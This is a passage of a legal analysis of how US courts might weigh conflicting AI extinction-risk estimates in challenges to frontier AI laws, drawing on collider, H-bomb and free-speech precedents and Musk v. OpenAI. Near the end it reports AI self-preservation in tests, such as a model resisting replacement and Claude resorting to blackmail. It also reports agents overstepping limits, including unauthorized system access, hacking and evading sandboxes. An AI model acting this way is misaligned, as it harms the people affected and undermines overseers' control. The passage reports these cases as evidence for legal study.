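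In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a larger group of researchers put more emphasis on grounding policy in credible evidence. But they, too, want governments to produce more of it, for example by requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who test AI models. Casper and colleagues think producing more evidence should be the first aim of regulation.

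Both sides therefore have reason to support a disclosure law like SB 53 even if they disagree about the danger.

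## How courts have treated small or unmeasured chances of catastrophe

Judges dealt with predictions of catastrophe, including the end of the world, long before anyone proposed a frontier AI law. In the closest precedents, they based their decisions on factors such as who was asking, how soon the harm might come and whether anyone could correct a mistake, and none of them calculated how likely the catastrophe was.

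### A lawsuit to save the Earth

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva in which physicists collide subatomic particles. They sued several US agencies and CERN, the European organization that runs the collider. They feared that the collisions could turn the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter, create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or produce particles called magnetic monopoles that would set off a runaway reaction.

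In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed a lawsuit over the safety of CERN's collider without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The US government submitted a CERN safety report that found no basis for concern. The plaintiffs, Sancho and Wagner, filed sworn statements disputing the collider's safety but acknowledged that other scientific theories existed. Gillmor explained that the two men could sue in federal court only under an environmental law that requires a study before any "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. She ruled that this involvement was not a major federal action.

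Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to sue because he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", not a credible threat. The judges added that a ruling against the US government would not stop a machine CERN controlled. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief, a group of physicists including two Nobel laureates had also told the court that the claim was speculative. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

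The Ninth Circuit used the phrase "speculative fear" to decide whether a private person could sue, though a developer could quote it against an AI law. Sancho and Wagner wanted a court to stop a project that Congress had helped to fund. In a challenge to SB 53, a developer would be asking a court to block a law that the legislature had already passed. California, as the defendant, would not have to show that it had a right to sue.

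Gillmor's closing remarks would help a state. She wrote that the collider debate concerned more than just physicists, and she quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that such policy disagreements belong in the political process. An AI law comes out of that process, but a state that restricts speech must still prove that the harm is real. The case would be a closer precedent for a suit by worried citizens to stop OpenAI from training a model. They could sue the company in control, but they would still have to show a credible threat.

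### A mistake that nobody could correct

In 1979, a federal judge restricted speech partly because of a possible global catastrophe. The political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose restricted nuclear data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

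In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren read sworn statements from experts on both sides. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in the article. The secretaries of state and defense warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. Warren considered appointing a panel of independent experts but decided it would only add more opinions. He found the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he also found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner, when only five countries had one.

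Warren compared the two mistakes he could make, without estimating the chance of nuclear war. Wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, but they can't bring back the dead. He called this difference a "disparity of risk" and blocked the technical parts of the article.

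On its own, this argument can't distinguish a serious danger from a far-fetched one, because extinction is irreversible whether its probability is 10% or one in a trillion. Warren had other evidence. Hydrogen bombs existed, nobody disputed what they could do, and he had found that the article contained concepts vital to making one. Nobody had proven that a country would use the article to build a bomb and start a war with it. A state that predicted extinction through superintelligence would also have to show that someone could build the dangerous system.

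The injunction could reduce the danger only if it kept the information secret. The magazine's editor said in a 1979 MPR recording that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written an article on the same subject after a week of research that began in public libraries, without any contact with *The Progressive*. The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to vLex's *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the government gave up after other newspapers published the secret information, and that the article appeared in November 1979. No appeals court decided whether Warren had been right.

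A law that stopped one company from releasing an AI model could fail in the same way if people could already download an equally capable model from another country.

### Gravity discounted by improbability

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951) contains the legal formula that looks most useful for an extinction claim. The Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, adopted a test from the appeals judge Learned Hand. A court must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much restriction of speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. In symbols, the restriction is justified if

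p × G > R

where p is the probability of the evil, G is its gravity and R is the damage to free speech. Hand had used the same reasoning in 1947 in a case about an unattended barge. As Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, explains, Hand suggested that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

Under the test in *Dennis v. United States*, even a very small probability of everyone dying seems to justify a large restriction. Vinson did not estimate the probability of the harm in that case, and he rejected the argument that the Communists' chance of success should decide it. He wrote that even a doomed attempt at revolution would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it. According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States*, the government had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution.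 In practice, the Court gave great weight to the gravity of the evil and discounted it very little for improbability.

Two of the justices who voted to uphold the convictions doubted that judges could make such predictions. Felix Frankfurter thought judges were not equipped to forecast events "still in the womb of time," and he deferred to Congress. Robert Jackson objected to making "a prophecy of that sort in the guise of a legal decision" because the answer would reflect only the judges' politics. He relied on the law of conspiracy instead. Hugo Black, who dissented, wrote that the founders knew free speech was dangerous and thought its benefits worth the risk.

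Frankfurter's view would help a state defend an AI law because it leaves forecasts to the legislature. However, *Turner* now requires substantial evidence for those forecasts.

Eighteen years after *Dennis*, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. Under that decision, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it, so a grave but distant danger is no longer enough. The imminence requirement partly addresses a criticism of the older test, reported in the encyclopedia entry *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, that judges who disliked what a speaker said could always foresee the worst.

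The Court did not overrule *Dennis*, but reinterpreted it in a *Brandenburg* footnote as consistent with the new rule. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Court applied Hand's formula to an order that restricted reporting on a murder case, and struck the order down. Courts can therefore still use the formula, but not to punish advocacy of a distant revolution.

A law that makes developers test their models or publish safety plans doesn't punish anyone for advocating a crime, so *Brandenburg* would not require California to prove that extinction is imminent. But the state's lawyers would be unwise to rely heavily on *Dennis*. Most of the defendants in that case received five years in prison for conspiring to teach and advocate a doctrine, and a judge may well see it as a warning against using frightening predictions to justify punishing speech.

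### One in a thousand and one in a billion

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court discussed actual probabilities. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, but most of the agency's evidence came from much higher exposures. The Court struck down the new limit, five to four.

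Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion held that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing benzene significant. He left the agency to draw the line between them and allowed it to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

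Hinton's 10% is a hundred times Stevens's higher figure. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% (one in 10,000) and Ng's one in ten million both fall between Stevens's two examples. So even a judge who trusted all three men equally would get a clear answer from the Benzene case only for Hinton's estimate.

Stevens was interpreting a workplace safety statute, not the First Amendment, and he expected the agency to base its finding on evidence. The new limit failed because the agency had not made the required finding. The case is a useful warning for drafters of AI laws, since Sanders's moratorium bill records only what Hinton believes.

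Three years later, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court considered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would not harm the environment. The commission had told its power plant licensing boards to use this assumption, although nobody had yet operated such a burial site. An appeals court found the assumption unreasonable because it ignored serious uncertainty, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". The commission had also discussed the uncertainties openly.

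Lower courts have reviewed other small risks in a similar way. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit accepted the Energy Department's conclusions about the threat that terrorists would attack or steal from a California laboratory that handles dangerous germs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012).

A state would like to quote O'Connor, but in both cases the agency had concluded that the danger was insignificant, and the courts let the agency proceed. Courts defer to whoever has the authority to make the prediction, whether it is alarming or reassuring, and they defer most to specialists. A state legislature that copies a few P(doom) estimates into a committee paper has a much weaker claim to deference than an expert agency that has studied the problem and explained what it doesn't know.

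### The expected-harm calculation

A supporter of an AI law might answer that the exact probability hardly matters when so many lives are at stake. The usual way to show this is to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die:

0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000

This is the expected number of deaths at LeCun's upper bound of 0.01%. It is an average over possible futures, not a forecast, because the actual toll from extinction would be either everyone or no one. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The estimates cover different periods, and Ng's is for only one scenario.

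| Estimate | Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, low end | 10% | 820 million |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, median | 3% | 246 million |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, median | 0.38% | 31 million |
| LeCun, upper bound | 0.01% | 820,000 |
| Ng | 0.00001% | 820 |

Even LeCun's upper bound gives a very large number, so cheap precautions can appeal to legislators who reject Hinton's estimate.

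Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, defended this kind of calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared would produce strangelets. Johnson sets out his figures for ten years of operation:

- The research would bring benefits worth $2.1 billion. Posner based this on $250 million a year, a number he said he had plucked out of the air and considered much too generous.
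- Building and running the machine would cost $1.7 billion.
- The chance of disaster was one in 10 million a year, or one in a million over the ten years.
- Human extinction would cost $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting because it might happen later.

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 trillion is equivalent to a loss of $500 million. The result is therefore

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion

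Posner concluded that the experiment might not be worth running. The calculation has an advantage over Warren's comparison of mistakes because its answer depends on the probability.

### Why judges do not stop at the product

Johnson attacked several of Posner's assumptions. He raised the research benefits to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These guesses are about as defensible as Posner's, but they turned a loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson appears to have left out Posner's doubling of the total to account for future generations, but including it reduces the gain to about $950 million, which doesn't affect his point. Most of the change comes from the guess about research benefits, so the danger of extinction hardly influenced the result.

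The value assigned to a life can change the answer far more. Posner chose $50,000 because he thought people would accept very little money to bear a tiny risk. Johnson replied that a death is just as bad whether it was likely or unlikely, and used economists' usual figure of $5 million. At that value, extinction costs $30 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $30 billion. Counting every year of human life until the sun makes Earth uninhabitable raises the total to $3.87 septillion. At the other extreme, American injury law generally awards nothing for death itself, so the loss might be zero if nobody suffered or survived to grieve.

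With the largest of these figures, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction comes to

10⁻¹² × $3.87 × 10²⁴ = $3.87 trillion

The calculation would then justify almost any restriction, including a ban on AI research based on a probability 100,000 times lower than Ng's. A judge who accepted it could almost never rule against the government, because the expected harm would outweigh any ordinary loss of freedom.

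The same method can support the opposite conclusion. Johnson notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking called the Large Hadron Collider vital if humanity was "not to stultify and eventually die out". A developer could similarly claim that AI has a small chance of saving humanity from a future pandemic. Both sides would then be multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability, and the judge would have to decide which guess was better.

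Very small probabilities are also the hardest to trust. Johnson cites an argument by three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the expert's reasoning is sound. If q is the chance that the reasoning is flawed, the total probability is

(1 − q) × p₁ + q × p₂

where p₁ is the expert's figure and p₂ is the chance of disaster if the expert's reasoning is wrong. Take Ng's one in ten million as p₁. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of extinction if it is. The total is then about one in 100,000, or 100 times his estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that he made a mistake.

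High estimates can be mistaken too, so a judge can't avoid this problem by choosing the more cautious expert. If there is a 90% chance that the reasoning behind a 10% estimate is flawed, and the risk is negligible in that case, the overall risk falls to 1%.

Finally, a law should be credited only with the part of the risk it removes. At LeCun's upper bound, removing the whole risk would save an expected 820,000 lives, so a disclosure law that removed a thousandth of it would save an expected 820. The injunction against *The Progressive* could prevent almost nothing once other newspapers had published the information.

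Expected harm can still be a useful tool for legislators, and Posner was asking whether Congress or a regulator should shut down an accelerator. A court reviewing a restriction on speech has the narrower job described in *Turner*, and the size of the possible loss is not enough to decide the case.

### Assessing the scientists instead of the physics

Johnson used the collider to show why ordinary legal tests work poorly for doomsday claims, and he wanted to give judges a better method than multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. He warned in 2009 that courts could soon face such claims about other technologies, including "artificially intelligent machines".

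Some courts will temporarily halt an activity if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer much greater hardship than the defendant. If the plaintiff claims an experiment could destroy the Earth, that harm outweighs any delay to the experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious. Judges can't check the physics themselves, and expert witnesses may not settle the matter because, as Johnson wrote, they generally fear for either their livelihoods or their lives.

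The usual rules for screening expert testimony don't solve this problem. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, a judge may consider whether a theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. But the decisive test of a black hole theory could destroy the planet. Johnson also gave little weight to acceptance by particle physicists, since the plaintiffs accused that community of misjudging the danger of its own experiment. AI researchers pose a similar problem because many work for the companies that a frontier AI law would regulate.

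He proposed that judges examine how likely the experts are to be wrong, and divided the possible causes into four groups:

- The underlying theory may be new or changing quickly.
- The scientists may have made mistakes in their data, calculations or software.
- Groupthink or an organization's culture may have led honest people astray.
- Ambition or self-interest may have influenced the conclusions.

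Physicists kept concluding that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, but their reasons changed. In 1999, physicists argued that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future. Two years later, theorists showed that the collider could make them if space has extra dimensions. By 2003, the safety case was that any such black holes would evaporate, but that was soon disputed in another paper. In 2008, CERN relied on new calculations and on observations of white dwarfs, a type of dense star.

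Johnson found that history unsettling but did not say the collider should stop. He thought a disaster unlikely and wanted a judge to hear evidence from both sides. The collider has since run for years without causing a disaster, as its defenders predicted, but that doesn't prove all their arguments were sound.

A judge can use his method to show that an expert's assurance of safety deserves less trust, but not to measure the danger. The method applies equally to people who predict disaster. A judge could ask whether Hinton's reasons have changed while his estimate stayed the same, and could ask LeCun why his estimate stayed low despite AI's progress in mathematics and programming.

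Johnson thought that refusing to hear such cases would leave scientists as the only judges of the risks they impose on everyone else, but that always choosing the safer option would let anyone who can describe a sufficiently complicated doomsday scenario stop an experiment. A judge reviewing an AI law has an easier task than the judge Johnson imagined, because legislators have already chosen a response. The judge can demand evidence for that response without deciding alone whether the world is in danger.

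## How a court would weigh conflicting estimates

The Supreme Court has already ruled on a prediction that divided qualified experts. After *Turner* went back to the lower court in 1994, the two sides spent another 18 months gathering evidence on whether cable companies would ruin local television stations. The record grew to "tens of thousands of pages", according to the Court's second decision in the case, in 1997, and included reports by economists, who disagreed about how badly the stations would suffer. The lower court's judges were divided, and the justices upheld the rule by five votes to four.

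### Reasonable, even if wrong

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion did not decide which economists were right. Although the record also contained evidence against Congress's conclusion, the judges had only to decide whether that conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's official summary calls this their "sole obligation" when they review such a prediction, and states that the question "is not whether Congress was correct as an objective matter".

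Suppose a legislature hears from Bengio, who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, and LeCun, who puts it below 0.01%, and passes a law because it believes Bengio. Under *Turner*, a company can't defeat the law just by calling LeCun to repeat his figure. It would have to show that no reasonable legislator could have drawn Bengio's conclusion from the evidence. The state does not have to refute LeCun, and a judge who agrees with him may still have to uphold the law.

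The rule would equally protect a legislature that believed LeCun and passed a weaker law, so two states could legislate on opposite predictions and both win in court.

However, deference helps a legislature only if it had conflicting evidence to weigh. Congress knew that cable systems had dropped stations, and its economists could argue about what would happen next. A record that contains only "20%" and "0.01%" shows that experts disagree but gives a legislator no reason to prefer either estimate.

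The vote in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* was also close. O'Connor (1997), writing for the four dissenters, agreed that Congress's predictions deserve deference, but thought judges have an independent duty to identify the government's real purpose, check that its findings are reasonable and compare the law's goals with its effects. Justice Breyer, who cast the fifth vote to uphold the rule, did not accept the majority's argument about unfair competition by cable companies. A state would therefore be taking a risk if it prepared only the minimum evidence the majority required or relied on a single justification for its law.

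### When doubt counts against the state

Under strict scrutiny, the justices examine the experts' work much more closely. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants*, California defended its restrictions on violent video games with research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and others. The majority objected that the studies showed a correlation, not that games cause aggression, and noted that Anderson had found similar effects from cartoons, which California had not tried to restrict. The Court held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

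LeCun's estimate would be much more useful to a company under this test. The company could argue that well-qualified experts disagree for serious reasons and that the state has not resolved the disagreement. It would not have to prove that the risk is below 0.01%.

Suppose a judge finishes a hearing believing there is a 40% chance that the worried experts are right about the danger. The state could still win under intermediate scrutiny, because a reasonable legislator might have found those experts more convincing than the judge did. On the same testimony, the state would probably lose under strict scrutiny.

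### Experts in the witness box

Nobody cross-examines a quotation in a committee analysis, but a trial judge can hear the experts in person. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs their testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
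- the expert used reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision suggests how to judge reliability. A judge can ask whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Most published P(doom)s would do badly on all five. Nobody knows the error rate of Hinton's intuition about extinction, for example, and he had no accepted method to follow. But the questions are flexible, and in 1999 the Court told judges to adapt them to experts who rely on experience.

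*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) would be a bigger obstacle. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he had repaired. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could reject the experts' opinions. A judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's own word, and may find that the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large.

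An AI researcher could have the same difficulty, with excellent data showing that a model tried to avoid replacement in a test but no calculation that leads from the test to a 20% chance of catastrophe. A judge could admit the account of the experiment and exclude the percentage.

These rules matter most when there is a jury to protect. A judge usually decides a constitutional challenge to a statute without a jury, and can hear doubtful testimony but give it little weight. When deciding whether to block a law temporarily, judges may even consider material that they would exclude at trial. A P(doom) estimate may therefore enter evidence fairly easily in such a case but have almost no influence on the result.

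### Comparing four experts

Consider four estimates: less than 0.01% from LeCun, more than 10% from Hubinger, about 20% from Bengio and 25% from Amodei. A judge without any training in computer science could still compare them in several ways:

- What event does the number describe? LeCun and Hubinger are talking about human extinction, Bengio and Amodei about broader kinds of disaster.
- What are the grounds? Bengio gave inputs that a lawyer can question one at a time. Hubinger's post contained a figure and an admission that Anthropic had no complete plan, but no calculation.
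- Does the witness's expertise cover the disputed step? All four know how developers train AI. None is an expert on how many people would survive an engineered pandemic.
- What does the witness stand to gain? Amodei runs an AI company and Hubinger works for it. LeCun has founded a company to develop his own approach to AI, and Bengio leads a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Such interests can push an estimate either way.
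- Has the witness been consistent? Bengio has become more optimistic and explained why. LeCun has narrowed his claims about what AI can't do, while his conclusion has stayed the same. Changing one's mind in response to evidence should count in a witness's favor.
- Do the answers hold up under cross-examination? A lawyer could ask LeCun for a deadline, Hubinger whether his figure assumes that safeguards fail, and Amodei how much of his 25% is extinction.

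If a company challenged SB 53, the most useful question the judge could ask all four would be how likely the harm the law addresses is, namely a frontier model contributing to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Their disagreement might shrink considerably, since the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey roughly agreed about a similar event.

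Federal judges can also appoint their own expert under Rule 706. A neutral expert could explain where the four witnesses disagree, which would help more than a fifth probability estimate. Finding one would be hard, because so many senior AI researchers have worked for the companies, signed one of the letters or publicly criticized the signers.

### The ruling in Musk v. OpenAI

One federal judge has excluded an expert's opinion because of the extinction probabilities in it. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming they had betrayed the company's charitable mission by pursuing profit. He hired Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the 2023 statement, as his expert on AI safety. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony.

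At a hearing in March 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether Russell had made an estimate. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years without a scientific basis. A constant annual risk of that size would compound to between 10% and 26% over the decade. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had not quantified the risk and cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that it exists.

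Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she found Russell qualified after nearly fifty years of work on AI, and she admitted three of his four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and effects on society.
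- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.

She excluded the fourth, that the risks of AI could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them adequately. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities he cited, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. She also applied Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might worry about themselves and their families.

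In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers considered a percentage from another expert, Paul Wazzan, who calculated damages for Musk. Wazzan had estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had followed no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers let him testify because he explained his four factors and how they led to his range. The factors included Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding and the stake Musk would have held under a 2017 proposal. She accepted that a new kind of question may need a new method, and held that the objection to his choice of factors concerned how much weight his testimony deserved, not whether to admit it.

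A wide range and an unusual method were therefore not disqualifying. Wazzan presented his own estimate and explained how he reached it, while Russell had cited numbers that he did not endorse. Bengio's four-step calculation would fall somewhere between the two. He could defend it as his own, but most of its inputs are themselves credences, whereas Wazzan took several of his from financial documents. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% allows for the opinions of everybody he knows, so a lawyer could object that he, like Russell, was partly passing on what others had said.

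A court could also exclude a resignation post like Coxon's. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's attempt to use posts that a former OpenAI executive wrote in May 2024 about his reasons for leaving, because they were hearsay with no other relevant purpose. But she allowed deposition testimony in which two former OpenAI board members answered questions about an article they had written. A lawyer who wants to prove what Coxon described should therefore call him as a witness.

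Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again during the trial, telling the judge on 30 April, "We all could die because of AI." NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she again refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe. She accepted that AI has risks but said the trial was not about them. She also said that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field, and that perhaps "one day in a federal court in this country we have that trial".

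Extinction came up anyway when Musk testified that he had helped to found OpenAI because AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy but "could also kill everyone". That was relevant to why he acted, whether or not the danger was real, just as the 2023 statement can support a finding that "there is concern". According to a trial report carried by SecurityWeek, Russell told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity. It is hard for an expert to discuss the race to build general AI without hinting at where he thinks it leads.

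The trial ended without a finding about AI's dangers. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The judge's order does not bind other courts, and it does not hold that extinction is too speculative for any trial. She was managing a dispute about a charity before a jury. In a challenge to a frontier AI law, the danger would be part of what the state has to prove, and a judge sitting alone would have less reason to worry about prejudice. But her objection to secondhand probabilities would still weaken testimony from an expert who only repeated Hinton's figure.

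### Other attempts to bring extinction into court

Protesters have tried to use the risk as a defense to criminal charges. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of the group Stop AI, went on trial in San Francisco for blockading OpenAI's offices in February 2025. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. She also subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena. A jury convicted her, and the San Francisco District Attorney called the verdict a rejection of the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

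The conviction is weak evidence of how jurors view extinction, because California's necessity defense requires an imminent harm and the lack of a reasonable legal alternative. A jury could believe that AI might kill everyone and still convict someone for chaining a door.

Governments and advocacy groups have since asked courts to stop AI development directly. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion against OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The state demanded that development stop until OpenAI has "third-party approved safety guardrails" (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026).

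On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) says the suit seeks to halt further development. The groups' lawyers include one from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California in the xAI appeal.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's 25% estimate and correctly quotes the event as things going "really, really badly". But its introduction goes well beyond what he said by claiming that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including everyone's death.

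These plaintiffs have one advantage over Musk. Rules of evidence generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it, so the groups could probably introduce Amodei's estimate against Anthropic without asking an expert to repeat it. They also quote Anthropic's stock market filing of 10 November, which warns that the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover. Companies face penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so the warning carries more weight than an interview. But it gives no probability, and companies have a reason to list every conceivable danger because investors may sue over one they left out.

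A complaint contains allegations, not findings. The advocacy groups would also have a harder task than a state defending a statute, because they have no legislative prediction to rely on and must persuade the judge themselves.

### Why an average does not settle it

A judge faced with 0.01%, 10%, 20% and 25% might be tempted to split the difference. The simplest way is the arithmetic mean:

(0.01% + 10% + 20% + 25%) / 4 ≈ 13.8%

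Forecasters often prefer to average odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The odds for the four estimates are about 0.0001, 0.111, 0.25 and 0.333. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of their product:

(0.0001 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.333)^(1/4) ≈ 0.031

Converting this back gives 0.031 / 1.031, or about 3.0%. The same four experts therefore yield either 13.8% or 3.0%, depending on the formula.

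If the judge thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean gives the overall chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean reflects the view that going from 1% to 0.01% is a big change of opinion, whereas that change barely affects the arithmetic mean. The table shows that the choice of witnesses affects the result just as much as the choice of method.

| Estimates averaged | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
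|---|---|---|
| LeCun, Hubinger, Bengio and Amodei | 13.8% | 3.0% |
| The same without LeCun | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| Ng instead of LeCun | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Andreessen instead of LeCun | 13.8% | 0% |

Replacing LeCun with Ng, who put one extinction scenario at one in ten million, cuts the geometric mean to about a sixth of its previous value. Replacing him with Andreessen, who said 0%, makes it zero, whatever the other three estimates are. A company could therefore make the geometric mean zero by finding one witness willing to say "zero". A state that preferred the arithmetic mean could raise it by adding another witness with an estimate as high as Hendrycks's.

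The four figures do not all concern the same event or period, so no formula could combine them into a meaningful number. Averaging them would be like averaging the chance of rain tomorrow with the chance of a flood this century.

None of the legal tests requires an average, and a mean of 13.8% adds no evidence beyond the four opinions used to calculate it.

### What incidents add

The advocacy groups' complaint relies on events as well as credences. Besides the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, it lists other incidents, citing news reports:

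- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database
- a false report to the Philadelphia police
- a way around a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data.

The complaint adds that companies were reportedly investigating thousands of other cases. A judge should not count these cases as attacks, because an investigation may find nothing.

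Logs and engineers' testimony can establish what happened in such an incident, so the two sides can agree on the facts even if they disagree about the future. The side disputing the risk can offer an innocent explanation, such as LeCun's view that the sandboxes were badly designed. If he is right, the incident still shows that a leading developer failed to contain its agents.

A court can also calculate a frequency from incidents. Suppose a company's agents carried out a billion tasks in a year and 1,000 of those tasks ended in unauthorized access to someone else's computer, a rate of one in a million. At that rate, ten billion tasks would produce 10,000 intrusions. A judge could check both figures and ask whether newer models do better, but could do neither with Hubinger's 10%. Without the total number of tasks, a judge can't tell from a list of frightening incidents whether AI agents are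 becoming more dangerous or just more common.

In a test, researchers can repeat a scenario, change one detail and see whether the model behaves differently. A developer can object that a test, such as the one in which Claude turned to blackmail, was artificial, but can't say that about a break-in at a real company. A state with both kinds of evidence can use the tests to explain why a model might evade control, and real incidents such as the break-in to show that agents do so outside the laboratory.

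None of the incidents listed in the complaint comes close to killing 50 people, so the claim that a loss of control could become catastrophic still depends on a prediction about more capable systems. That prediction requires less extrapolation for a billion-dollar cyberattack than for extinction, because such an attack would differ from the July incident mainly in scale, while extinction would require AI to defeat every human attempt to stop it.

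Lawyers would also have to present the incidents as admissible evidence. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article as hearsay when its author was not a witness, and a trial judge could treat the news reports in the complaint the same way. Company logs and sworn testimony would be much better. SB 53 could help produce such evidence because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

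### One record, two laws

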